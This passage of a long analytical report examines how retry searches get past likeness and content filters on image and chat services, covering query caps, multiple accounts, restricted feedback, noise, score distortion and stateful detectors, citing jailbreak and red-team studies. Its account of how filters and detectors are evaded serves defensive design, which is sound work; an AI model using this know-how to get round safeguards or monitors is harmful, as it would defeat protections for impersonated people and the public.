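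A filter can produce false negatives when its threshold is too loose. Suppose people still recognize the protected person slightly beyond the distance at which the filter stops blocking. The blocked ball is then surrounded by a shell of recognizable faces that the filter allows. A user who tries to get as close to the target as the filter permits will reach this shell from any direction, without relying on luck.

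In 128 dimensions, a shell reaching just 1% beyond the threshold has about 2.6 times the volume of the ball inside it. This exaggerates the problem for real faces, which don't fill the space evenly. If faces varied in only 12 dimensions, the shell would have 13% of the ball's volume. A stricter threshold would remove the shell, but it would also produce more false positives.

Other false negatives occur because the embedding doesn't reflect how good a likeness is. A good likeness can have an embedding far from the registered one, and a slightly stricter threshold won't catch it. A user can find such a picture by chance, and then the retry arithmetic applies, or can learn from the filter's verdicts what such pictures have in common.

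Głuch and Urbanke's results suggest when a classifier's errors will be hard to learn through repeated queries. They studied attacks that make only small changes to each input, by an attacker who knows the task and the learning method but not the training examples. They asked how many queries this attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as one who knows the classifier completely. They proved that the number is large when the classifier's possible error sets are so varied that no single set of changes works against many of them.

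In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, two classes of points lie on parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, makes many small, local errors, and the number of queries needed to attack it grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If a classifier instead separates the lines with one straight boundary, an attacker could succeed with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the training examples, because two points are enough to locate the boundary. Głuch and Urbanke also show that adding randomness to a classifier can increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

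Scattered errors protect against a user who wants a reliable recipe, but not against one who needs a single picture and so has to find only one gap. In the image service example, the forger's results would stay close to the blind-retry figures if the filter's errors were scattered, and would be much better if it had a consistent weakness. None of this research measured which kind of error is more common in current likeness filters.

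The user also has to recognize success. This is fairly easy with faces, although people who made facial composites were poor at picking out their own best ones. It is harder with technical text. Someone without training who asks a chatbot for dangerous chemical instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer that slipped past the filter from a wrong one that the filter had no reason to block. More attempts would give that person more answers without making it easier to pick out a correct one.

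## How small a query budget would have to be

If every retry gives the user another chance, a company can limit the number of retries. A query budget is a cap on how many queries, or how many blocked queries, a user may make in a period. The retry arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose again that the filter misses each forbidden output with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. If the company will accept a chance *a* that a determined user gets at least one forbidden output through, the number of forbidden attempts *B* must satisfy

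*B* ≤ log(1 − *a*) / log(1 − *p*)

| Miss rate per attempt | Largest budget for a 10% chance | Largest budget for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 692 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 |
| 5% | 2 | 13 |

Real attempts are not independent, so an average miss rate is an unreliable basis for choosing a query cap. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends testing image services on whole sequences of edits instead of single prompts. Such tests would directly measure how often a user succeeds within a given number of tries.

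The formula also counts only forbidden outputs. A company that could reliably identify those would block them all, so a cap used in practice has to count something else.

### What a cap can count

The simplest cap counts every query regardless of content, so it limits a search even if the filter flags nothing. But it restricts heavy users most. In *Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation* (2023), participants designing a building wrote an average of 39.2 prompts each. At four pictures per prompt, each counted as a query, that would be about 157 queries, more than most volunteers in the Kent trials needed to recreate a face.

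If only blocked queries count against the budget, people who never trigger the filter use none of it. The forger also uses none for part of the search, because early pictures that look nothing like the protected person pass. False negatives don't count either, so a user who has found a gap in the filter can keep exploiting it without using up the budget. The honest users who do use up some of their budget are those like the novelist, whose queries get blocked.

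A company could instead count near-duplicates, meaning repeated attempts at much the same thing. This comes closest to counting the search, but editing and resubmitting is also how most people work. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) found that in the median session, nine out of ten successive requests involved an edit to the prompt. Some people also resubmit prompts unchanged. In the logs that Xie and colleagues studied, one user of the image model Stable Diffusion submitted the same prompt 1,010 times, perhaps to see how much the pictures varied.

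The count would also have to carry over between conversations. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how chatbot users revised their requests for stories. They grouped prompts whose openings shared at least half of their three-word sequences, then matched each prompt to the most similar earlier one. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. Leaving out follow-up instructions such as "make it about a cat" raised that figure, but a counter that restarts with each conversation would still miss many revisions. A user can also reword a request enough to escape a simple similarity test.

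The last option is to count rounds. Rounds measure the user's effort fairly well, but not the filter's exposure, because one round can include four pictures or 81. A cap on rounds therefore works only if the service also fixes the number of pictures per round. The cap also burdens people who prefer many small changes to a few large ones. The enterprise users spent a median of 32 seconds between submissions, so they would use up ten rounds in about five minutes.

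### Two scales of search

People who search for a face by choosing among pictures reach an acceptable one after tens to a few hundred pictures. Automated searches that receive only a filter's verdicts have had far larger budgets. For example, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) allowed 9,600 queries per forbidden request for one method and 250,000 for another, and assumed that an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

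A cap of 1,000 queries would leave those methods with about a tenth of the smaller budget and 0.4% of the larger one, but it wouldn't interrupt a typical composite session. A cap that stops an automated search may therefore have no effect on a person's search.

This is an inference across two very different tasks. The automated searches had to get a fixed harmful request past a text filter, with only the filter's verdicts as feedback. The witnesses and volunteers had to produce a likeness, could see every picture, and had no filter to get past. Someone who had to produce a likeness and also get it past a filter would need more queries than a witness. The automated budgets are also upper limits, and a search can succeed with far fewer queries.

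People can also need tens of thousands of queries or more to find a vulnerability. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its text filters, they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about one per 53,000 queries for the older pair and one per 113,000 for the exchange classifier, although two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise rate. A vulnerability counted as high-risk only if a single method got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The number of queries needed probably depends more on the breadth of the goal than on whether a person or a program is searching, and a forger who wants one picture of one face has a much narrower goal.

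### How often ordinary users retry

Xie and colleagues divided image-prompt logs into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than 30 minutes. The median session had four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, but the averages were 10.2 and 13.7 because a minority of sessions were very long. A session can cover several ideas, and attempts at a single image are usually shorter, as in the threads from the other Midjourney log. The architectural designers were more persistent, averaging 8.4 prompts per idea and in one case using 24.

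Story writing has a similar pattern with a longer tail. Among story prompts that users revised at least once, the median set of versions had three prompts and three-quarters of sets had seven or fewer, but the largest had 1,811.

A block makes some users leave and others push harder. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which a chatbot happened to refuse a prompt with ones in which the same model answered a nearly identical prompt. Kireyev could measure the effect precisely in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

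Of the users who wrote again after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated, for example by trying to manipulate the model. A moderation tool had scored these conversations as at least slightly risky, so they are weak evidence of how someone would react to a blocked book cover. Deshmukh and colleagues found a weaker tendency to retry sensitive story requests. After a refusal, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text, compared with 8% after an answer.

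Refusals are fairly rare, though estimates vary. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that about 2.5% of replies in one large chat log and fewer than 1% in another were refusals. Kireyev found rates from 1.9% to 21.8% for ordinary traffic in the same two collections, depending on the model. Both studies counted refusals by the chatbot itself, and Kireyev's count included refusals for lack of ability, so neither measures how often a separate output filter blocks people.

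### What caps of 10, 50 and 200 would do

None of these studies reports how many sessions would exceed a given cap, but the Midjourney figures allow an estimate. The table assumes that session lengths follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of four prompts and an average of 10.2. It also assumes four pictures per prompt, a cap that resets with each session, and only honest users.

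| Cap per session | Sessions stopped if the cap counts pictures | Sessions stopped if the cap counts prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 24% |
| 50 | 20% | 3% |
| 200 | 3% | 0.2% |

The curve is a guess, and the figures for the largest caps depend on it most. The top left figure is more reliable because the median session had four prompts, so at least half of all sessions produced 16 pictures or more, whatever the shape of the curve.

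A cap of ten pictures would end a search like EFIT-V's in the second round, a cap of 50 would allow six rounds, and a cap of 200 would allow almost 25. A cap of 200 would rarely restrict honest users, but it would also let most witnesses finish. A cap of ten would stop nearly every search by selection, but also most ordinary sessions.

Caps over longer periods affect more people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied 30,394 Midjourney users over about five weeks, and 4,008 of them (13%) wrote more than ten prompts. A cap of 50 pictures for the whole period would have stopped at most those users. The 13% figure is probably too low, because the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the prompts they had collected, including any that used a reference picture. In the Midjourney log used by Xie and colleagues, the median user wrote 12 prompts in four weeks, so the same cap would have stopped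 nearly half of the users.

Counting only attempts at the same image would restrict users much less. Only 645 threads in the five-week log reached ten prompts, so a cap of ten prompts per image would have affected at most 2.1% of users. But ten prompts produce 40 pictures, about as many as the fastest group in the Kent trials needed. The cap would also have interrupted some of the architects' work.

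A cap on blocked queries depends on how often the filter blocks harmless outputs. The next table gives the average number of harmless outputs a user could request before reaching the cap.

| Share of the user's harmless outputs blocked | Cap of 10 blocks | Cap of 50 blocks | Cap of 200 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 5.27% | 190 | 949 | 3,795 |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 400 |

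The first rate is the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newer text filter flagged, counting every flag as a mistake. The second comes from *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), which tested filters for image generators on harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. In the best result, on an older version of Stable Diffusion, the filter still blocked 5.27% of them. The third is an assumed rate for the novelist, whose variations all lie close to a registered face.

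The budgets in the section's first table apply to the forger's blocked queries, because every forbidden attempt before the first success is blocked. With a 1% miss rate, a cap of ten blocks would limit the forger's chance of success to about 10%. An ordinary user would almost never reach that cap, but the novelist would reach it after about 20 pictures. Counting blocks separates the forger from the general public much better than counting all queries, but it doesn't separate the forger from the novelist.

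The share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how common forbidden requests are. Anthropic's filter flagged five exchanges in every 10,000. If one exchange in 10,000 were forbidden and the filter caught it, four of the five flags would be mistaken. If four were forbidden and the filter caught them all, only one flag would be mistaken. The flag rate alone isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

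### The limits that services publish

Major services already limit use, mostly in ways that seem designed to ration computing power. According to Google's *About AI usage limits*, business customers get between 5 and 300 images a month from Nano Banana Pro in Slides and Vids, depending on their plan. Users who reach the limit can continue with an earlier model. A request to "try again" counts if it generates a response, so a blocked request that produces nothing may not count toward the limit, whereas a cap on blocked queries would count it.

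Since May 17, 2026, Google has limited personal accounts by how much computing they use instead of counting images. Each user's allowance refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly limit. Longer chats and more complex prompts use more of it. Subscribers get larger allowances, up to 80 times the standard one on the most expensive plan. Before the change, free users could make or edit up to 100 images a day, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini's daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. That would have covered 12 rounds of an EFIT-V search.

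OpenAI lets free ChatGPT users send unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, but limits images separately, according to its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) dates the unlimited messages to the week of August 10. The university version includes three image generations in any 24 hours, according to a June 2026 OpenAI help page quoted in the University of Illinois' *generative AI, ChatGPT EDU, Licensing*. At one picture per generation, a ten-round search would take 27 days, but users can spend credits to go faster.

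None of these figures is a limit on blocked requests, and most of them rise when the customer pays more. A cap meant to stop searches would fail if customers could pay to raise it, because a determined user would do so.

### Several accounts

A cap of *B* queries per account lets someone with *m* accounts make *mB* queries. If the filter misses 1% of forbidden outputs and the company wants to keep a user's chance of getting one through below 10%, it can allow ten blocks to a user with one account. If users can easily open five accounts, it can allow only two blocks per account.

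The strength of a cap therefore depends on what an account costs. Suppose each account costs $19.99 a month, the price that 9to5Google gave for Google's AI Pro plan, and allows 50 queries a month. A search of 300 queries would take six accounts for one month or one account for six months, and would cost about $120 either way. A search of 250,000 queries in a month would take 5,000 accounts and cost about $100,000. If accounts are free, the searcher only has to sign up for them, which a program may be able to do as easily as it submits queries.

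The threat of losing an account discourages repeated attempts. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* warn that anyone who tries to break the rules with its image editor will be suspended or banned without a refund. This deters a subscriber more than someone with many free accounts, and it would be a harsh penalty for a novelist.

If queries are counted by network address instead of by account, a person who uses several networks gets several budgets. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical story prompts coming from different addresses. They thought the simplest explanation was one person using several networks, and had to merge the addresses to estimate how many people were involved. Counting by address can also leave hundreds of people in an office or university with a single budget, because they share one address.

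Any cap applies only to a company's own service. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out that people who run an openly available model on their own hardware pay for equipment and electricity, not for each image.

### When one success is enough for everyone

A cap also limits each user separately, but people share what they find. Suppose 100 people each make ten attempts against a filter with a 0.1% miss rate. Each has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%. If that person publishes a method that works for others, those users can succeed on their first query, and even a cap of one query would not stop them.

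Ordinary users already reuse each other's prompts. Xie and colleagues found 16,950 prompts in the Stable Diffusion log that more than one person had submitted, and 182 that at least ten people had. Some were as short as "cat", so many of the matches were coincidences, but others were long enough that copying is more likely.

People trying to get around a chatbot's rules show signs of the same thing. Among sets of revised story prompts that included such an attempt, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the first one came in the opening prompt 83.1% of the time. Most of these users apparently already had a method, rather than developing one in response to refusals. The study doesn't show where they got it, but a limit on retries would do little to stop someone who doesn't need to retry.

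How useful a discovery is to other people depends on what was found. A prompt that once produced a forbidden likeness may produce a different face for the next person, but a consistent weakness in the filter will work for everyone until the company fixes it. If the goal was a single fake photograph, the finder can post the picture itself, and then no one else needs to use the image service.

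## Limiting what the filter tells the user

A query budget limits how many answers a user gets. A company can also make each answer less informative, so that a search needs more of them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a formula for this in attacks on language models. If each response carries at most *I* bits about what the attacker wants to learn, and the attacker accepts a chance ε of failing, the number of queries *n* must satisfy

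*n* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

This limit, like Teytaud and Gelly's, is the information a search needs divided by the information each answer provides. Halving the information per answer therefore doubles the minimum number of queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven language models, using attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, get harmful answers or recover deliberately erased text. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and a few dozen if they saw its written reasoning.

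These attackers adapted each query to earlier responses. Attackers who only kept paraphrasing the same request gained little or nothing from the extra information. Limiting feedback should therefore slow users who learn from it, but not users who retry blindly. The experiments measured what models reveal in their own responses, so applying the results to a filter's verdicts is an inference.

### From a score to silence

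An image service could tell the user more or less about each verdict. The table gives the maximum information in each kind of answer.

| What the user sees | Bits per picture, at most |
|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 |
| "Allowed", or one of ten reasons for a block | 3.5 |
| "Allowed" or "blocked" | 1 |
| Ten pictures together, or none if the filter blocked any | 0.1 |
| A harmless substitute that the user can't tell from a normal result | 0 |

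A score is even more useful to the user than its 6.7 bits suggest because, unlike a plain verdict, it shows which of two blocked pictures came closer to passing.

Experiments on image classifiers show how much this matters. A program makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. According to Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, powerful searches can succeed within dozens of queries if the classifier returns scores, but need thousands if it returns only a label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of queries for label-only searches.

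When a filter gives its reason for blocking an output, how much the user learns depends on what they already know. A forger trying to copy a protected face learns almost nothing from "this resembles a real person". The same message would help someone whose request might break several rules, because it identifies the one that triggered the filter.

A plain pass-or-block verdict usually carries much less than one bit. If the filter blocks 99 of every 100 pictures a user tries, each verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. The user learns little from each block because it was expected, but the rare picture that passes provides 6.6 bits.

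Delaying a verdict slows the search but doesn't reduce the information in the verdict. A wait of one minute per picture would add five hours to a search of 300 pictures and 20 minutes to a session of 20. Withholding a whole batch of ten because one picture is blocked also reduces the information, but honest users lose the other nine.

Silently substituting a different output reveals the least, provided the user doesn't notice. However, a forger who has been getting close likenesses of one person and suddenly gets a stranger could guess that the output was replaced. *Blacklight* (2020), which describes a defence for image classifiers, discusses returning misleading outputs to suspected attackers but uses plain rejection instead.

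Most of these measures still let the user see the allowed pictures. The user can compare them with the goal and keep the closest, as witnesses using EFIT-V could without any verdicts. Limiting feedback therefore does more to hide gaps in the filter than to stop someone from improving a likeness.

### A leaderboard that repeats old scores

The closest worked-out theory comes from machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle. Entrants receive examples without the answers and submit predictions, usually many times. A public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the examples, and the organizers keep the rest for the final ranking. Entrants who keep adjusting their predictions to raise the public score may fit chance features of the public examples (overfitting), which raises their score without improving their model.

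An entrant can raise a leaderboard score this way even with random guesses. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated an entrant who submitted sets of random yes-or-no answers, reversed any set that scored below 50%, and combined the sets by majority vote. On a leaderboard that used 1,000 examples, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The combined answers would have been no better than guessing on new examples.

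Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives less feedback. It works as follows:

1. The program calculates the error rate of a new submission.
2. If this beats the best rate released so far by more than a set margin, the program releases the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, it releases the old best rate again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an entrant's first submission has an error rate of 30%. If the second has 29.5%, the entrant sees 30% again. If the third has 28%, it beats 30% by more than the margin, so the entrant sees 28%. If the fourth has 35%, the entrant still sees 28% and doesn't learn that submission's actual error rate.

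The margin hides small improvements, which are often luck, so the entrant can't collect and combine them. It also limits how often the leaderboard can show anything new. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a margin η only about 1/η times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Blum and Hardt showed that everything the Ladder reveals over *t* submissions fits into

(1/η + 2) log₂(4*t*/η)

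bits. With a margin of 0.1, that is 184 bits for 1,000 submissions and 303 bits for a million. A leaderboard that released every score, rounded to the nearest 0.1, could reveal about 3,500 bits and 3.5 million bits respectively.

This limits overfitting because an entrant's next submission can depend only on earlier answers. If few sequences of answers are possible, the entrant can make only a limited range of submissions, and a large enough set of examples will score all of them accurately. With *k* submissions and *n* examples, the Ladder's error is at most around (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, a deliberate attack can raise the error to around √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions.

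Honest entrants seem to lose little when a leaderboard limits its feedback. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality and got almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard. The differences were not statistically significant, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

### Where the Ladder is weak

The simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each team, so it relies on nobody using several accounts. Zheng extended the guarantee to an entrant with *M* accounts, with a maximum error of around (*M* log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Extra submissions still make little difference, but ten accounts require about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also described a stricter version that avoids this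 problem by comparing each submission with the scores already on the shared leaderboard.

The scores that the Ladder releases can also reveal too much when there are few examples. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a competition with 120 samples, about a third of them used for leaderboard scores, and 1,000 features unrelated to the answers. At each step, the simulated entrant added to its model the feature that had produced the last released improvement. After ten steps, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, but its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than always guessing the average. The researchers proposed releasing a score averaged over random resamples of the data, so that small improvements are harder to trace to a particular feature.

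*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added random noise to both the comparison and the released score. For *n* examples, this lowered the guaranteed bound on error from around 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also found an attack that keeps the original Ladder releasing new scores. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, or three percentage points for 10,000 examples, mostly neutralized the attack.

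### Applying the rule to a filter

An image service could adapt the Ladder by repeating its block whenever a new picture is nearly identical to one it has already blocked. The user would get a new verdict only after changing the picture by more than a set margin. None of the leaderboard studies tested this proposal. *AdvQDet* (2024) lists a similar measure among five possible responses to a suspected attack on an image classifier. In that measure, the system returns the stored output for the earlier, similar query, which gives the user no new information.

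Reusing the first verdict for near-copies could greatly reduce a user's chance of getting a forbidden picture through. Suppose the filter misses 1% of forbidden pictures, and a user generates 100 of them that fall into five groups of near-copies. If the filter judged every picture independently, the user would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If only the first picture in each group got a new verdict, the chance would be 4.9%. Real verdicts on near-copies are not independent, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

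The service should reuse an earlier decision for a near-copy only if that decision was a block. If it also reused "allowed" decisions, one mistake would let through every near-copy, including any that resembled the protected person more closely. The service should compare each new attempt with the picture the filter actually judged. If it compared each attempt with the previous one, someone who moved away from the protected face in small steps would stay blocked even after reaching a completely different face.

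The Ladder's guarantee doesn't apply to this rule because it only covers the accuracy of a competition's public score. The organizers still have unused examples for choosing the winner, so an inflated score may mislead other entrants for a while but doesn't decide the competition. A filter has no second stage, and a user who gets one forbidden picture through already has what they wanted. The rule gives the user fewer chances and makes it harder to learn from them, but it can't prevent the filter from making a mistake on its first verdict.

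The comparison also fails because entrants need the leaderboard to know how well they are doing, while a user can judge a picture by looking at it. People who use several accounts are a problem for both the leaderboard and the filter. A forger could submit a near-copy of a blocked picture from a new account and get a new verdict, unless the service compared pictures across accounts.

### Fresh and fixed randomness

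A company could also add a random amount to each score before comparing it with the threshold. Pictures near the threshold would then sometimes pass and sometimes not, so the user would find it harder to tell which changes had helped. Głuch and Urbanke found that randomness can increase the number of queries needed to exploit a classifier's errors, which gives some support to this idea.

However, if the filter adds fresh noise to every query, a user can resubmit the same picture and may get a different result. The chance that it passes at least once grows with every retry, just as it does with new pictures. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the noise is fixed, resubmitting the same picture always gives the same result.

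Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, a method that adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote among the classifier's answers. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture through a classifier and calculated how accuracy would change if an attacker kept resubmitting the picture. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew if each attempt used fresh noise, but stayed constant if every attempt used the same noise. Fresh noise gave lower accuracy even when each vote used 100 copies.

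Fixed noise can also weaken a defence. Lucas and colleagues also compared fresh and fixed noise in three defences against attackers with full access to the classifier. Two worked about equally well either way. The third, DiffPure, classified 88% of pictures correctly under attack with fresh noise but only 67% with fixed noise. Alternating among three fixed noise patterns restored accuracy to 88%, and someone who resubmitted the same picture would get at most three different chances.

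Fixing the noise for each request doesn't stop a user who makes small edits. If the noise depends on the exact picture, changing one pixel produces new noise and another chance to pass the filter. A service could give near-identical pictures the same noise, but it would need the same similarity test as the rule for repeating blocks. Using one noise pattern for every picture would avoid that test, but it would only move the boundary to a new fixed place, which a user could still learn.

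### Distorting the scores

Three defences published in 2026 let a classifier keep returning scores but make them misleading. In one, Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the classifier's raw scores by a random number, which makes the classifier look more or less confident without changing its top label. An attacker who compares the scores of two pictures can't tell whether they differ because of the pictures or the random number.

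The other two defences don't need randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) replaces the smooth relationship between the true score and the reported one with a jagged line, so a better picture sometimes gets a worse score. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) calculates which way the scores would lead a search and alters them to lead it elsewhere. This second defence makes the classifier take about 15% longer to answer.

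All three groups tested their defences against Square Attack, a search that tries random changes and keeps those that appear to help. The table shows how often the attack made the classifier mislabel a picture. Each group used its own classifier and query limits, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Defence | No defence | Ordinary search | Search adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random multiplier, 0.5 to 10 | 100% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
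| Jagged line | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Misdirected search | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

The search adapted to the random multiplier averaged ten answers per picture to cancel some of the randomness. With a wider range of multipliers, from 0.5 to 1,000, the search succeeded 42.5% of the time. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated answers could remove the effect.

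In the last row, the adapted searches did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Averaging doesn't help against a defence that always returns the same answer, and it uses up queries. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how a search designed specifically for this defence would do. In tests by Fu and colleagues on one version of an older defence, the ordinary search succeeded on only 26.6% of pictures, but a search that could reverse direction when it stopped making progress succeeded on 77.8%.

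Defences that distort scores add little to a filter that shows only "allowed" or "blocked". They deliberately leave the classifier's top label unchanged to preserve its accuracy, and that label is all such a filter shows. Fu and colleagues write that their method "neither helps nor harms" against searches that use only labels. Score distortion is useful mainly to a company that can't hide its scores, for example because its customers set their own thresholds.

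### What honest users need to know

Secrecy also affects people whom the filter blocks by mistake. Suppose the novelist's invented face happens to resemble a protected one. If the message is "this picture is too similar to a real person", the novelist knows to change the face or ask for a review. After a bare refusal, they might waste several more queries changing the clothes, the background or the wording. After a silent substitution, they might think the generator is poor and never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

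Companies already explain some of their restrictions. Anthropic tells users on a help page that it blocks some higher-risk requests to its Opus 5 and 5.5 models or sends them to a less capable model, and that it is adjusting its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI applies temporary extra checks to some accounts and may offer a retry with a faster, less capable model. On its help page, it promises that this control won't silently switch models in Codex, its coding tool.

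Users object when they think such systems have misjudged them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out, and quoted a plan to notify users whose requests the checks had rerouted. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that restrictions have created friction for people working in good faith, and lets them regain access by verifying their identity. That helps security professionals, but it is a heavy requirement for someone who wants a book cover.

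A service can explain why it blocked a picture without giving much help to someone searching for a way past the filter. The novelist needs to know which rule the picture appeared to break. A forger usually knows that already and would gain more from a score showing how close each attempt came to passing. For a protected face, naming the rule and hiding the score seems better than hiding both. This works less well when a filter enforces many rules, because the reason could show a user which part of a request to disguise.

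Telling the novelist which protected person the face resembles would make the mistake easier to correct, but it could also reveal who had registered with the service. Giving only a general reason avoids this, but the novelist then has to guess which features to change.

Appeals matter more when the filter also blocks near-copies of pictures it has already blocked. With an ordinary filter, the novelist can often get past a mistaken block by generating a slightly different picture. Under this rule that picture would be blocked too, but a human reviewer could correct the mistake. An appeal does give the user another verdict, but it is slow, and a forger has good reason not to show a reviewer a recognizable picture of the protected person.

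## Detecting a search by linking similar queries

A filter that stores earlier pictures can detect signs of a search as well as repeat its old blocks. Dozens of similar pictures can suggest that a user is working toward a particular face, even if no single picture is suspicious. Unrelated requests, such as a lighthouse and then a birthday cake, don't form this pattern.

Researchers first developed this method, called stateful detection, to protect image classifiers. An attacker who wants a photograph of a dog mislabeled can change it only slightly, so they keep sending nearly the same picture. *Blacklight* examined eight attacks of this kind and found that consecutive queries were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of harmless images.

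### From one account to all users

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. They trained a neural network to encode each picture as 256 numbers, so that a picture and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy of it get similar numbers. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

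The detector worked almost as fast as its design allowed. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Each attack was detected about once every 51 queries, and the detector can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries to compare. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have had to open hundreds or thousands of accounts.

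Accounts are often cheap, though, and *Blacklight*, whose final version appeared in 2022, gives an example in which an attacker lost six accounts and still got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Its own detector ignores accounts and compares each picture with recent pictures from all users:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the picture and rounds the pixel values to coarse steps.
2. It slides a small window across the pixels and turns the contents of each window into a code, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse.
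3. It keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the picture if more than 25 of its codes match those of an earlier picture.

A slight edit leaves most of the windows unchanged, so the fingerprints overlap. The detector caught all eight attacks, usually after two to nine queries. When it refused every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. If the detector refuses a query instead of closing the account, an honest user flagged by mistake loses only one answer. The false-positive rate was 0.37% for photographs that shared a search keyword and 1.74% for frames from the same collection of videos.

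These fingerprints probably wouldn't help the imaginary image service much, because two portraits drawn from the same prompt can appear to show the same person yet share hardly any windows of pixels. Fingerprints should work better when a user edits only one part of an existing picture. To link redrawn faces, the service would have to compare what the pictures show, for example with embeddings.

### Why wider searches are harder to detect

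A detector can link more of the queries in a search by accepting looser matches, but then it also links more unrelated pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out how this trade-off limits detection.

They began with a simplified detector that sorts pictures into boxes and flags any picture that lands in the same box as an earlier one. Each harmless picture tends to fall near the centre of its own box. The attacker starts from one of these pictures and adds random changes with a standard deviation of β box widths. If a single number describes each picture, the share of attack queries that the detector catches, *D*, and its false-positive rate, *F*, satisfy

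*D* ≤ 1 − 2[1 − Φ(1/(2β))](1 − *F*)

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve.

| Spread of the changes (β) | Highest detection rate, 1% false positives | Highest detection rate, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 box widths | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 27.8% |

In this model, detection depends much more on how widely the attacker varies the picture than on the false-positive rate. Accepting ten times as many false positives barely helps when the attacker varies it widely.

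A second theorem covers detectors that flag any query within a set distance of an earlier one. If δ is the attacker's change and *M* is the average distance between harmless pictures, then

*D* ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ *R* × *M* / (1 − *F*)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and *R* measures how unevenly the detector's similarity measure stretches real distances. Since *R* is at least 1, this limit is weak until the attacker's changes are about as large as the differences between unrelated pictures. Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with two detectors, one of them from *Blacklight*. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and larger changes made the trade-off worse.

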